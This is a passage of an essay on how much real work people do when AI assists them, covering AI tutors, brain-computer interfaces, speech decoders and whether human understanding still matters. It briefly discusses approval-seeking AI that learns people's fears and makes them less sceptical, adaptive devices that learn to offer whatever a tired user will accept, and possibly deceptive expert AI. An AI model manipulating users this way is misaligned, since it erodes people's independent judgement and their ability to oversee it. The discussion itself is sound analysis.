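Others avoid the help. Chalkbeat reports that the Tennessee students largely ignored Khanmigo, asked it about other things, or tried to talk it into giving them the answers. They had to click to open it until January 2026, when Khan Academy made it open automatically. Oreopoulos and Low found that students still in the remedial programme had about as many chats per week that spring as in the previous autumn, even though they were practising for longer. The extra click doesn't seem to have been what stopped them. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that the tutor already works well for keen students who want to be taught, but that few students treat it as a tutor.

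Some evidence suggests that people will choose the harder mode if they have a reason to. Students with the Turkish tutor sent it more messages over the sessions and began to offer their own attempts at solutions, though they had no other tool to ask. The university students in the trial by Li and colleagues learned more even though they could presumably still use ordinary chatbots. When asked what they valued about their course's AI, about half mentioned practice and exam preparation, while only 2% mentioned support for critical thinking. They seem to have liked the harder work because it would help them pass.

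Gallegos gave some university students advice before a final exam on how to use their course's existing AI assistant to learn. They began to treat it more like a tutor and found it more useful. They also scored 0.21 standard deviations higher, and their chance of passing rose by 12 percentage points. This is encouraging because the assistant didn't have to withhold answers. But the exam gave these students a clear reason to learn. Someone using AI to finish a report by Friday usually has no exam to prepare for, and an assistant that asks what they have tried so far will only delay them.

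## Which brain-computer couplings leave the human part real work

In a brain-computer interface, the AI comes between a person's brain and what they are trying to say or do. A student using a chatbot can see which words came from it and can stop using it, but people with severe paralysis often have no good alternative to the interface. How much of the work the user does depends on what the device needs from their brain. At one extreme they must produce every keystroke, and at the other the device needs nothing they are aware of.

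### Typing with fingers that can't move

The most straightforward devices decode attempts to move. When a paralysed person tries to bend a finger, the motor cortex, which controls voluntary movement, still produces the activity that would normally bend it. Electrodes record this activity, and a decoder works out which movement the person attempted. T18, a man with a spinal cord injury, types this way on a standard keyboard layout, using 30 finger movements, three for each finger. *Learning-related population dynamics in right and left dorsal premotor cortex* reports that he started at 30 to 40 characters per minute and reached 110 with practice. At one bit per character, 110 characters per minute is about 1.8 bits per second.

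A simple language model helps the decoder with doubtful letters, but T18 decides what to write and makes every keystroke. His speed roughly tripled, and most of that gain probably came from his own improvement. The researchers kept the decoder's design the same and recalibrated it each day only because brain signals drift. The decoder had more data to learn from over time, but its accuracy stayed level while his speed rose.

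Healthy people can learn to control such devices too. In *Learning to operate an imagined speech Brain-Computer Interface* (Bhadra, Giraud and Marchesotti, 2025), 15 people spent five days operating a two-command device by imagining syllables while electrodes on the scalp recorded their brain activity (electroencephalography, or EEG). They improved on average, though some did much more than others, and a control experiment showed that they needed continuous feedback on what the device was decoding to improve.

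Some users want to do the work for its own sake. The paralysed participant in *A high-performance brain–computer interface for finger decoding and quadcopter game control* hit 76 targets a minute by attempting to move three groups of fingers, then used the same movements to fly a simulated quadcopter through rings. The participant wanted to fly a quadcopter more than anything else the implant might make possible. An autopilot could have flown the course, but that would have defeated the purpose, as having a robot throw the basketball does in Angle's example.

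### A speech implant that guesses the words

Decoding speech is harder and relies more on AI. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes a man called T15, who is paralysed and has almost lost intelligible speech because of amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. He used his implant at home for more than 3,800 hours over 19 months and kept a full-time job. He produced 183,060 sentences at an average of 56 words per minute, compared with 6.3 when he typed with a head-controlled mouse.

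When T15 tries to say a sentence, 256 electrodes record activity in the part of his motor cortex that controls speech. Every 80 milliseconds, the decoder estimates which speech sound he is attempting. A language model then searches for the most likely sequence of words, from a vocabulary of 125,000. After he finishes, a larger language model compares the best candidates, so the text can still change a second or two later.

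When T15 repeated sentences from a screen, the device got more than 99% of the words right. It was less accurate in conversation, where, by his own strict ratings, 53% of his sentences came out exactly right and he corrected another 13%. He rated 26% as mostly correct, which leaves about 8% that were wrong. In the sentences he corrected, he changed about one word in eight.

T15 therefore chooses what to say and how to say it, while the language model selects the words that best fit his brain signals. Because he knows what he was trying to say, he can notice mistakes and fix them with his eyes or a cursor. His listeners can't always do the same. He rated the sentence "he was also creating a video game for killer whales" only mostly correct, but it is grammatical, and nobody else could tell which words he hadn't intended.

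*Recommendations for promoting user agency in the design of speech neuroprostheses* compares the decoder's language model to autocorrect and warns that it may change a message towards what people usually say. Jokes and unusual phrases are presumably most at risk. Someone who wanted to discuss a video game for killer whales, for example, might have to correct the device. The paper also says this risk should be judged against what decoders can currently do, which seems fair, because a device without a language model would make many more mistakes.

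It is less clear whether T15's brain learned anything. His speed rose from about 30 to more than 50 words per minute when he switched from trying to voice the words to mouthing them silently, which he found less tiring. The software also retrained itself on new sentences as he used it. His brain's response to speaking stayed fairly similar for 18 months, so the software may have done most of the adapting.

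*Superintelligence, Superintimate*, an essay on AI and neural implants, likens decoding from the motor cortex to restoring a broken wire between intention and action. The comparison fits T18's keyboard better than T15's speech system, which also guesses the next word. To measure how much the guessing matters, Nagarajan (2026), in *Slow-Fast Brain-Computer Interfaces*, suggests running the same recorded brain activity through the decoder alone, then with AI completion, then with completion that takes account of its own uncertainty. The person's contribution would be identical each time, so any difference in the output would come from the assistance.

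### A copilot that finishes the movement

Shared control gives the AI a larger role. UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025) describes a system by Johannes Lee, Jonathan Kao and colleagues in which the user wears an EEG cap, which requires no surgery, and tries to steer a cursor or a robotic arm. Because EEG signals are noisy, a second AI system uses a camera to track the decoded movements, infers the user's target, and helps them reach it.

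All four participants, three healthy and one paralysed from the waist down, were significantly faster with the copilot. The paralysed participant used the robotic arm to move four blocks into place in about six and a half minutes with AI, and couldn't complete the task without it. The bioengineer Eduardo Fernández said in Science Media Centre Spain's *AI used to improve brain-computer interfaces for people with paralysis* (2025) that this participant controlled the cursor almost four times better with AI. He also pointed out that only one patient took part and that the tasks weren't everyday ones.

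Fernández may be right that the copilot helps without taking control away from the user, but success at the task can't establish this. With four blocks on the table, a copilot that could see them would need at most two bits from the user to select the next one to move, and could do the rest by itself. Giving the copilot scrambled brain signals and counting how often it still moved the right block would show how much the user was contributing.

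*Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces* (Douglas, Di Vincenzo and colleagues, 2026) compared different amounts of help. Thirty healthy people worked in pairs in a simulated kitchen. Each controlled a robot and had to get a particular food and drink to their own place at the table. With the least help, they steered the robot with their eyes and chose its actions by imagining hand movements. With shared autonomy, they looked at a destination and the robot drove itself there. With full automation, they chose only the food or drink.

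| | Least help | Shared autonomy | Full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful trials | 2 of 15 | 12 of 15 | 10 of 15 |
| Average time to finish | 483 seconds | 425 seconds | 151 seconds |
| Average time spent giving commands | 250 seconds | 143 seconds | 17 seconds |

Leaving nearly everything to the user clearly didn't work. The difference between the other two modes could be due to chance. Under full automation, no pair ran out of time, so all five failures must have been deliveries of the wrong food or drink. The robots were quick and capable, but in that mode the whole meal depended on the EEG decoder, which in offline tests told imagined left from right only 59% of the time, when guessing would get 50%.

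Users could cancel a command only before the robot acted on it, by clenching their jaws, which the device detected 96% of the time. Most still preferred full automation because it was less work. They felt slightly more in control with shared autonomy, though that difference could also be due to chance. Full automation limited them to meals the designers had planned for. They might be able to have the wine without the pasta, but to try a new recipe they would have to go back to giving detailed instructions.

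A copilot could also make it harder for people to learn. Bhadra and colleagues found that their participants needed to know what the device was decoding, and an AI that corrects weak signals without showing that it has done so may hide this from them. This matters most in settings such as stroke rehabilitation, where the aim is for patients to recover their own movement. Nagarajan warns that too much assistance in rehabilitation can remove the effort and mistakes that people learn from. The chatbot that gave Turkish students the answers caused much the same problem.

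### Signals sent into the brain

Devices that send information or electrical pulses into the nervous system often leave the person more to do. A trial published in 2025 tested a retinal implant, PRIMA, in 38 people who had lost their central vision to macular degeneration. Each received a chip two millimetres wide under the retina. A pair of glasses with a camera projects an image onto the chip, which stimulates the retinal cells that still work. Of the 32 people tested a year later, 26 could read at least two more lines of an eye chart than before.

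The PRIMA chip is in the eye, so it isn't strictly a brain implant, but it supports a sense in the same way. It supplies a crude picture, and the user does all the reading. They have to learn over months of training to recognise letters in the picture, they decide where to look, and they can look again if a word makes no sense.

Memory stimulation is more experimental. In 2018, Robert Hampson and colleagues worked with epilepsy patients whose doctors had placed electrodes in the hippocampus to locate their seizures. The hippocampus is a part of the brain needed to form memories. The patients looked at pictures and later tried to pick them out from others. The researchers modelled each patient's brain activity during successful attempts, then stimulated the hippocampus with the patterns the model predicted. Patients' memory scores rose 35% to 37% over their own baselines.

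Youssef Ezzyat, Michael Kahana and colleagues tried a different approach in the same year with 25 patients who were learning lists of words. Their software detected brain activity that usually preceded forgetting and stimulated the brain only at those moments, which raised the chance of recalling a word by about 15%. The patients later recalled the words without stimulation, so they kept the benefit for that list, but the next list would be as hard to learn as before unless the device was on. They also wouldn't be able to tell if the stimulation had strengthened a mistaken memory, since a false memory feels like any other.

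Adaptive deep brain stimulation leaves the person nothing to do while it operates. In Parkinson's disease, *Superintelligence, Superintimate* explains, the device monitors a brain rhythm that accompanies symptoms and adjusts the stimulation within ten milliseconds. The patient can't approve or veto any single adjustment, and neither the patient nor the doctor can inspect why a learning system made it. The essay proposes keeping such a system within limits that doctors have approved in advance, and saving earlier versions so that doctors can go back to one that worked.

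By design, the patient's judgement plays almost no part in this loop, and few people would mind. A patient wants a steady hand so they can write a letter, and the device has no influence on what they write. So whether the human part has real work depends on which task we mean.

### Fifty bits or two

Zheng and Meister's way of counting information shows how much of a sentence can come from the machine. As an illustration, suppose someone wants to send a reply of 50 characters. English carries about one bit per character, so the sentence contains some 50 bits. If an AI system writes four possible replies and the user picks one, the user contributes

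log₂ 4 = 2 bits

and the AI has settled everything else.

Choosing one of 27 keys (the letters and a space bar) on an ordinary keyboard takes about 4.75 bits, so typing a 50-character message takes about 238 bits. T15 reached 2.9 bits per second with his cursor in a test of clicking on squares in a grid. At that rate, spelling out the message would take him 82 seconds. With a perfect predictor, he would supply only the 50 bits he had to decide himself, which would take 17 seconds. Picking one of four replies would take less than a second, plus the time to read them.

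Going from 238 bits to 50 removes only what anyone could have predicted, such as the *u* after a *q*, and the user still makes every choice that distinguishes this sentence from another. When the number drops further to two, the AI makes most of those choices.

Picking one of four replies hardly needs an implant either. T15 selected from larger squares faster with an eye tracker, at 2.6 bits per second, than with his neural cursor, at 1.7 bits per second. The implant was better for small targets.

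Abbreviations are somewhere in between. *Multi-System Cognitive Steering for Generative Communication* (Lacosse, Tano and McNamee, 2026) tested whether AI could expand the first letters of words into sentences. A person could type h-w-t-g-o-a-p instead of the 28 characters in "he wanted to go out and play", but the same letters also fit "how we think governs our actual perception". With only the letters and a few common words, the AI often guessed wrong. When it also had a description of the scene, the speaker's emotion and their reason for speaking, its top five guesses included an acceptable version up to 88% of the time, about twice as often as without it.

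However, no disabled person used the system. Another AI model had written the test sentences to fit the same emotions and reasons, and an AI judged whether the guesses were close enough. A real device would have to work out by itself whether its user was frustrated or joking. Still, the design sensibly has the user begin with a sentence in mind, so they can recognise it in the list or see that it isn't there.

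The number of bits a person sends through the channel doesn't measure the thinking that came before. Someone who has spent a month weighing the risks of an operation may only need to answer "no", which is one bit. Someone who reads four drafts carefully may understand all of them better than the AI's usual users understand what they type.

A high bit rate doesn't guarantee understanding. A typist can copy a manuscript at ten bits per second without following any of it, and anyone can spell out a sentence in a language they don't know. So an implant's speed wouldn't by itself show how much of the thinking its user was doing.

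### Whose words they are

Bradford Smith, who has ALS and can't speak, was the third person to receive a Neuralink implant and has used it in several of these ways. In *Nonverbal Neuralink Patient Is Using Brain Implant and Grok to Generate Replies*, Tangermann reports that Smith edited a video by moving a cursor with his thoughts, and that an AI copy of his old voice read the narration. Smith also had Musk's chatbot Grok turn his notes into full answers to people's questions on X. "I am responsible for the content, but I used AI to draft," he said.

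Another time, a friend asked Smith for gift ideas for a girlfriend who loves horses. An AI system offered several replies, and he chose one that suggested a bouquet of carrots. He called the idea creative and funny, and openly acknowledged that it wasn't his.

*Control and Ownership of Neuroprosthetic Speech* distinguishes a user's control over the output from its accuracy and from whether the user owns it. Smith's case helps show the difference. He had little control over the reply's mention of carrots and had no intended sentence for it to match. But he read the reply, liked it and sent it, which seems enough to make it his message, even if the machine generated the joke. In the killer whales example, by contrast, T15 did intend to say something in particular, but some of the words that came out weren't his.

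We hold politicians responsible for speeches others wrote for them. But people know that politicians have speechwriters, whereas Smith's friend might have taken the carrots as a sign that Smith was in good form that day. *From Neurons to Conversation* (2026) proposes calling a system's output "co-expression" rather than transcription if it paraphrases or continues what the user says. It also recommends that such systems show how confident they are and let users undo changes quickly and limit how much the AI completes.

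These are good suggestions for device design, but it would be unfair to make disabled people label their sentences when everyone else can send AI-written emails without saying so. *I, Robot?* (2025) cites research in which people who use communication aids worried that they would seem lazy or inauthentic if they relied on AI-written replies.

Refusing the help also has a drawback, because typing by eye movement is slow. Lacosse and colleagues put it at about ten words per minute, compared with about 150 for ordinary speech. By the time someone has spelled out a witty reply with their eyes, the conversation has usually moved on. A person who picks an adequate reply in two seconds may have more influence on what their friends talk about than one who writes a perfect reply too late, but this depends on whether they can still slow down when the exact words matter.

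Nagarajan proposes a system that would do this automatically. It would complete words quickly when the brain signals are clear and little is at stake, offer alternatives when its prediction is uncertain, and ask for confirmation before anything important. Ordering lunch would therefore be faster than consenting to surgery. The system would have to identify what is important to its user, which is difficult because the user may care more about a birthday message than a bank form.

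Nagarajan also worries about systems that keep adapting. If a device treats a quickly accepted suggestion as a success, it may learn to offer whatever a tired user will accept. Nagarajan calls this "neuroadaptive overfitting", and defines it as a change in assistance for which

ΔP > 0 while ΔG < 0

where *P* is some short-term measure such as speed, and *G* is a goal that the user or doctor chose beforehand, such as saying what one means. Nobody has yet shown that it happens in people with implants. But a speed test would miss it, so researchers who report words per minute should also ask users whether they would have put it that way themselves.

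### When the answer simply arrives

Neuromedia, the imagined implant that delivers answers straight into thought, is at the far end of this range. The person might still choose the question, but the device would find or work out the answer. If users, like Lotte, couldn't tell which thoughts came from the implant, they would seldom think to veto one.

T15 can catch his implant's mistakes because he knows what he meant to say. Someone who asks a device how many moons Saturn has doesn't know the answer, so a wrong number would feel just like the right one. This difference matters more than how closely the device is connected to the brain. A speech implant can be wired into the cortex and rely heavily on AI and still leave its user in charge, because the user decides what counts as correct. A device that answers factual questions can't leave its user in charge in this way, however slow or clumsy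 the connection is.

Users who already understood the subject would keep some defence against false information. An astronomer, for example, would be suspicious if the implant supplied the claim that Saturn has three moons. The device could also mark its contributions, perhaps with a faint tone, although people might stop noticing it after a few weeks.

### What makes a human part more than vestigial

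One candidate condition for real work is that the person comprehends what they pass on, but that isn't enough. The official who signs every AI recommendation may understand each one perfectly and still make no difference to any of them. T15 meets the condition, and so does Smith if he reads the drafts. Someone who passed on a diagnosis from neuromedia without following it would not.

Another is the ability to correct the result. This comes closer, but a cancel button doesn't provide it unless the person can tell when to press it. The kitchen robots' users could cancel, yet somebody still got the wrong order in a third of the fully automated trials. The corrections also have to improve the result. In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues combined, people often made the results worse by overruling a more accurate AI. T15 avoids this problem because the standard is what he meant to say,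 so even a much better AI would need him to say whether it had got the sentence right.

The third candidate test of whether someone does real work is growth in their own ability, but it is too strict. T18 became a faster typist, but he can't type at all with the implant switched off. *AI Extenders* (Hernández-Orallo and Vold, 2019) defines devices like his as "cognitive extenders", which are much the same as Krakauer's competitive artifacts. Yet he chooses every letter, so it would be absurd to call him vestigial. Growth is useful instead for telling whether a device has made someone more capable in themselves or has restored a channel they had lost.

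| Coupling | Comprehends what is passed on | Can correct it | Own ability grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing with attempted finger movements | Yes | Yes | Yes, but only with the device |
| Speech implant | Yes | Yes, at some cost in time | Unclear |
| Robot with shared control | Yes | Partly, before it acts | Untested |
| Choosing an AI-written reply | If they read it | If they can reject them all | Probably not |
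| Retinal implant | Yes, with training | By looking again | Yes, but only with the device |
| Memory stimulation | Yes | Hardly | Memories last, the ability may not |
| Adaptive deep brain stimulation | No | No | Not its purpose |
| Neuromedia (imagined) | Perhaps | Only if they notice | Doubtful |

The first two conditions together seem about right for devices that express what someone wants to say or do, and finger typing and speech implants already meet them. AI-written replies meet them only when the user reads the options and has time to refuse them all. If a random choice among the four replies would have served as well, as it might for thanking someone for a parcel, the user contributes almost nothing to the wording, and probably loses little as a result.

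Almost all of these devices restore something that illness or injury took away, so their success is not evidence of what they could do for healthy people. Communicating at 56 words per minute transformed T15's life, but that is little more than a third of the speed of ordinary speech. The healthy volunteers in the EEG experiments controlled cursors and robots less well than they could have with their hands. There is still no good evidence that an implant helps a healthy person understand a subject better.

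An implant meant to help healthy people think would probably also have to work with areas of the brain outside the motor cortex. Activity in T15's motor cortex reflects an attempt to speak, so he has already decided to say something by the time the decoder detects it. Areas involved in memory and private thought contain much that a person would never choose to express. *Superintelligence, Superintimate* suggests limiting commercial decoders to the motor areas unless the user gives informed consent to more. The limit is mainly meant to protect privacy, but it would also let users decide what to pass on before the decoder detects it.

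## Whether understanding matters when the AI is reliable

T15 has to check what his speech implant writes because only he knows what he meant to say. In most other work, people check an AI system because it makes mistakes, and they will have less reason to check once it makes fewer than they do. In *Understanding-First AI Engineering*, Zhu, Lu and Ding (2026) ask what use human understanding would still have if AI could produce and verify results better than any person. They answer that people would still need it to work out what they want and to agree on shared priorities, and that some would want it out of curiosity. Their examples are imagined, and they have no evidence from real systems.

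Many defenders of understanding start from the practical worry that people who don't understand a problem can't tell whether a machine has solved it.

### Trying to buy a solution

In a 2026 editorial in *Science*, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Robert West of the Swiss university EPFL warned that people may have little time left to keep AI intelligible. *When the Creation Becomes Opaque* (2026), a commentary on the editorial, quotes their fear that we will depend on systems we can "neither adequately understand nor effectively guide". But people can guide many things without understanding them. A taxi passenger doesn't need to know how an engine works, because she can see where the taxi is going.

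John Wentworth, who studies how to make AI do what people want, expects people who outsource intellectual work they couldn't do themselves to ask for the wrong thing and to be unable to tell an expert from a charlatan. He also expects them not to notice when the result is bad, so they can't improve it by trial and error. His essay *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023) opens with a comic video of such a client, who asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. The expert can't get the client to see that this is impossible.

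He gives a grimmer example in *When Money Is Abundant, Knowledge Is The Real Wealth*. Louis XV of France, one of the richest people in the world, died of smallpox in 1774. In the same year, a dairy farmer protected his wife and children from it by giving them cowpox. Thousands of healers claimed they could protect people from smallpox, and the king could not tell which of them was right.

However, he could have found out without understanding immunity. In London in 1721, doctors inoculated six condemned prisoners with smallpox itself in return for their freedom. All six survived, and one of them then nursed smallpox patients without falling ill. Six people are too few to prove much, but a larger trial of the same kind could have picked out the farmer's remedy from the useless ones.

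A reviewer of Wentworth's essay similarly replies that validating an idea is easier than coming up with it, because comprehending an idea is easier than inventing it. This sort of checking therefore still takes some understanding. A trial takes much less understanding, but it needs an outcome that anyone can recognise, such as not dying of smallpox.

Wentworth was also writing about AI that might be wrong or deceptive. A reliable system would be the honest expert, and a good one would patiently explain why nobody can draw the lines. The client's half of the problem would remain, because even a perfect answer to the wrong question is no use.

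### Proofs that nobody has to follow

The best examples of checking without understanding come from mathematics, such as the computer-checked proof of the four color theorem. The theorem fits in a sentence, so people could confirm that the programs had checked the right claim.

That step is essential because Lean "only checks proofs, not statements", as *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) points out. *AI4SLT* (2026), which describes how people and AI built a library of statistical theory in Lean, reports three false statements that survived several rounds of the AI's own review. One of them used the area of a rectangle as an upper limit on the area under a curve. This works if the curve only falls from the rectangle's top left corner, but this curve could also rise. The AI kept restructuring its proofs until a human found counterexamples. Lean did keep the AI from completing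 a proof of a false statement, but it wouldn't have stopped the AI from proving something true that nobody had asked about.

Checking that a program does what people want is harder, because they usually describe what they want in ordinary language. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) reports an audit that found faults in the formal specifications of 80 programming problems. In 21 of them, whoever wrote the specification had misinterpreted the task. Some of the task descriptions were also ambiguous. One requires dates in the form mm-dd-yyyy but doesn't specify whether single-digit months and days are acceptable. A program could provably meet a specification that rejects 3-7-2026 and still not work for people who write dates that way.

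AI is starting to write the specifications too, and *AuXSpec* (2026) warns that it can get them wrong. One remedy is to test a specification on particular cases. Someone who knows that 03-07-2026 should pass and 13-40-2026 should fail can help check a specification for dates without being able to read it. But this catches only the mistakes somebody thought to test for. Even experts may need several attempts to say what they want. According to *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026), the engineers who verified seL4, the core of an operating system, had to revise their specifications extensively to match the behaviour they intended.

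Outside mathematics and software, there is often no precise statement to check. Suppose a city asks an AI system to reduce the average time ambulances take to arrive. The system moves ambulances from the outskirts to the centre, where most calls come from. The average falls, but people in the outskirts wait longer. The council can verify the average and still miss this, unless somebody realises that an average can improve while some people do much worse.

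A more capable system would probably mention the problem before anyone asked, and could explain it in two sentences. But the council would then have to decide how much longer people in the outskirts should wait so that others wait less, which requires understanding the trade-off. As AI improves, people need to know less about how it gets its results, but they still need to know what they are choosing between. *When the Creation Becomes Opaque* sets a similar standard for intelligible AI. People needn't follow every detail of a system, but they should be able to find out what it is designed to optimise, how uncertain its answer is, and who is responsible if it does harm.

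AI may eventually fail even that standard. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) quotes a researcher at a leading AI company who imagines systems that couldn't explain their feats to us even if they tried, just as we couldn't explain to a ten-year-old how a language model works. A ten-year-old can still choose between the beach and the zoo while their parents handle the insurance. This arrangement works well if the parents are good, but children can do very little about it if they aren't.

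Horvitz and West also warn that systems with detailed information about people may learn which fears and needs lie behind their preferences, and that systems designed to win approval may gradually make people less curious and less sceptical. If the council has come to want whatever the system recommends, its wishes are no longer an independent check on the system. A record of correct answers doesn't help, because there may be no correct answer to what the council should want. Understanding offers some protection, but probably not much, since people who know how advertising works still buy what they see advertised.

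### Lemons, limes and blackouts

People have long relied on things they didn't understand. *That Unsettling Feeling When AI Works but We Don't Understand Why* gives the example of willow bark, an ancient remedy for fever and pain that people trusted long before chemists identified salicylic acid. James Lind showed in 1747 that citrus fruit stopped scurvy, but the explanation, vitamin C, came almost 200 years later. The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* adds that astronomers predicted the movements of the planets for a thousand years using epicycles, circles moving on other circles. The predictions were useful even though the planets don't move that way.

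In the 1860s, the British navy replaced the Mediterranean lemons it used to prevent scurvy with West Indian limes, which are just as sour but have much less vitamin C. Many doctors thought the acid prevented scurvy, so they had no reason to object. Steamships had shortened voyages, so few sailors were at sea long enough to fall ill, but scurvy returned on polar expeditions. The navy had a reliable remedy but didn't know which part of it had to stay the same. Regular trials or an AI system that knew about vitamin C could also have caught the mistake. But if people rely on AI for such knowledge, they need some way to manage when it isn't available.

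Pritchard doesn't consider dependence on technology a problem in itself, but accepts that it leaves people exposed if the technology fails. He expects people with good intellectual character to adapt, and to avoid becoming so reliant that they can't function without it. They probably would adapt better than others, but a careful and open-minded person who knows no medicine still can't run a hospital ward during an outage.

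Societies usually deal with this risk by training a few people. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching officers to navigate by the stars when GPS seemed to have made it unnecessary, then brought the subject back in 2015, partly because of fears of cyberattacks. Motorists who rely on GPS were not expected to learn it. Zhu and colleagues propose something similar for AI. A system would repair a fault in a service immediately, and an engineer would later reconstruct the fault in a separate copy of the service, where mistakes do no harm. They also want organisations to test whether a new team has the expertise it is taking over, because a database of answers is little use to people who can't connect them with what they know.

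All this costs money, and a second AI system from another company may be a cheaper backup than a trained human. It would help if the first company had an outage or doubled its prices, but not if an attack or a shared flaw disabled both systems. For some work, people can't provide a backup at all. Even biologists who understand proteins very well couldn't produce AlphaFold's predictions by hand. Resilience is therefore a good reason to keep enough people able to run hospitals and power grids at a basic level, but it gives hardly anyone a reason to understand the Riemann proof.

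Better AI should fail less often. But people will also get less practice at handling failures, and will probably depend on AI for more when one happens, so the need for trained people may shrink more slowly than the number of failures.

### Understanding as an achievement

Carter and Nielsen end *Using Artificial Intelligence to Augment Human Intelligence* by accepting that machines may one day outdo people at most or all mental tasks. They think people would still gain from learning to think in new ways. Learning to play chess or Go well is a pleasure even though machines play better. The benefit of telling stories often comes more from making them and from the relationships formed along the way than from the finished story.

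*Epistemic Value and Achievement* (Whiting, 2012) sets out and criticises a more formal argument by Pritchard. Pritchard counts a success as an achievement if it comes from a person's own ability and took either considerable skill or overcoming a serious obstacle. He expects people to prefer an achievement to a mere success even when there is no practical difference between them, and concludes that achievements are valuable for their own sake. Since he also holds that understanding is always an achievement, he concludes that the same is true of understanding.

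Whiting objects that understanding is sometimes too easy to be an achievement. A gardener who sees slugs eating his lettuces understands at once why the plants are failing. If his son sees the slugs and tells him, the gardener understands just as well, but most of the credit belongs to the son. This objection matters more as AI gets better at explaining things. If understanding were valuable only as an achievement, clearer explanations would make it less valuable, and it would be odd to ask for worse explanations for that reason.

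Whiting also argues that achievement could explain only the value of *coming* to understand something, not the value of understanding it afterwards. So someone who wants the achievement should work on a problem before asking an AI system about it, but someone who just wants to understand can ask straight away.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* describes another account, in which the philosopher Jonathan Kvanvig bases the value of understanding on its connection with curiosity. This account can explain why understanding matters in the lettuce example, because the gardener wanted to know what was wrong with them, but it doesn't extend to everything people depend on, because nobody is curious about all of it.

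The encyclopedia also mentions that counting the blades of grass on a lawn could be an achievement, though a trivial one. So even if understanding is valuable in itself, people have to weigh it against other uses of their time. Someone who would rather spend an evening with friends than study a proof isn't making a mistake. This seems a fair reply to the view that all adults have a duty to understand things for their own sake. It is less convincing for children, who can't know whether they will enjoy understanding a subject until they have understood some of it.

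### Who has to understand

These reasons apply to different people, and better AI affects some of them much more than others.

| Reason to understand | Who needs to | As AI improves |
|---|---|---|
| Catching its mistakes | Some experts | Weakens |
| Making sure it solved the right problem | Whoever set the task | Weakens, except where the task involves a choice of goals |
| Deciding what one wants | Everyone, about their own choices | Remains, but good explanations make it easier |
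| Governing together | Officials in some depth, voters in outline | Remains |
| Coping if the system fails | Trained teams for essential services | Weakens slowly |
| Its value in itself | Anyone who wants to | Unaffected |

When everyone needs to understand something, a basic understanding is enough. A voter can grasp the ambulance trade-off in a few minutes. Zhu and colleagues note that a materials scientist and a community representative can both understand a new technology well enough for their own purposes without knowing the same things about it.

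The reasons that require years of study apply only to some people, but someone still has to do the studying. Curiosity will probably always attract people to prime numbers, but it may not attract enough people to learn how to restart a regional power grid. Employers now pay for such expertise because they need it every day, and they will have less reason to if AI does the daily work. Zhu and colleagues suggest that institutions could fund people to maintain this understanding even if it did nothing to improve the AI's results, though they don't predict that anyone will. Universities already do this on a small scale for subjects such as Akkadian, an ancient Mesopotamian language that a few hundred scholars can read. Maintaining the expertise to run a power grid would take more people than that, and they would also need to practise.
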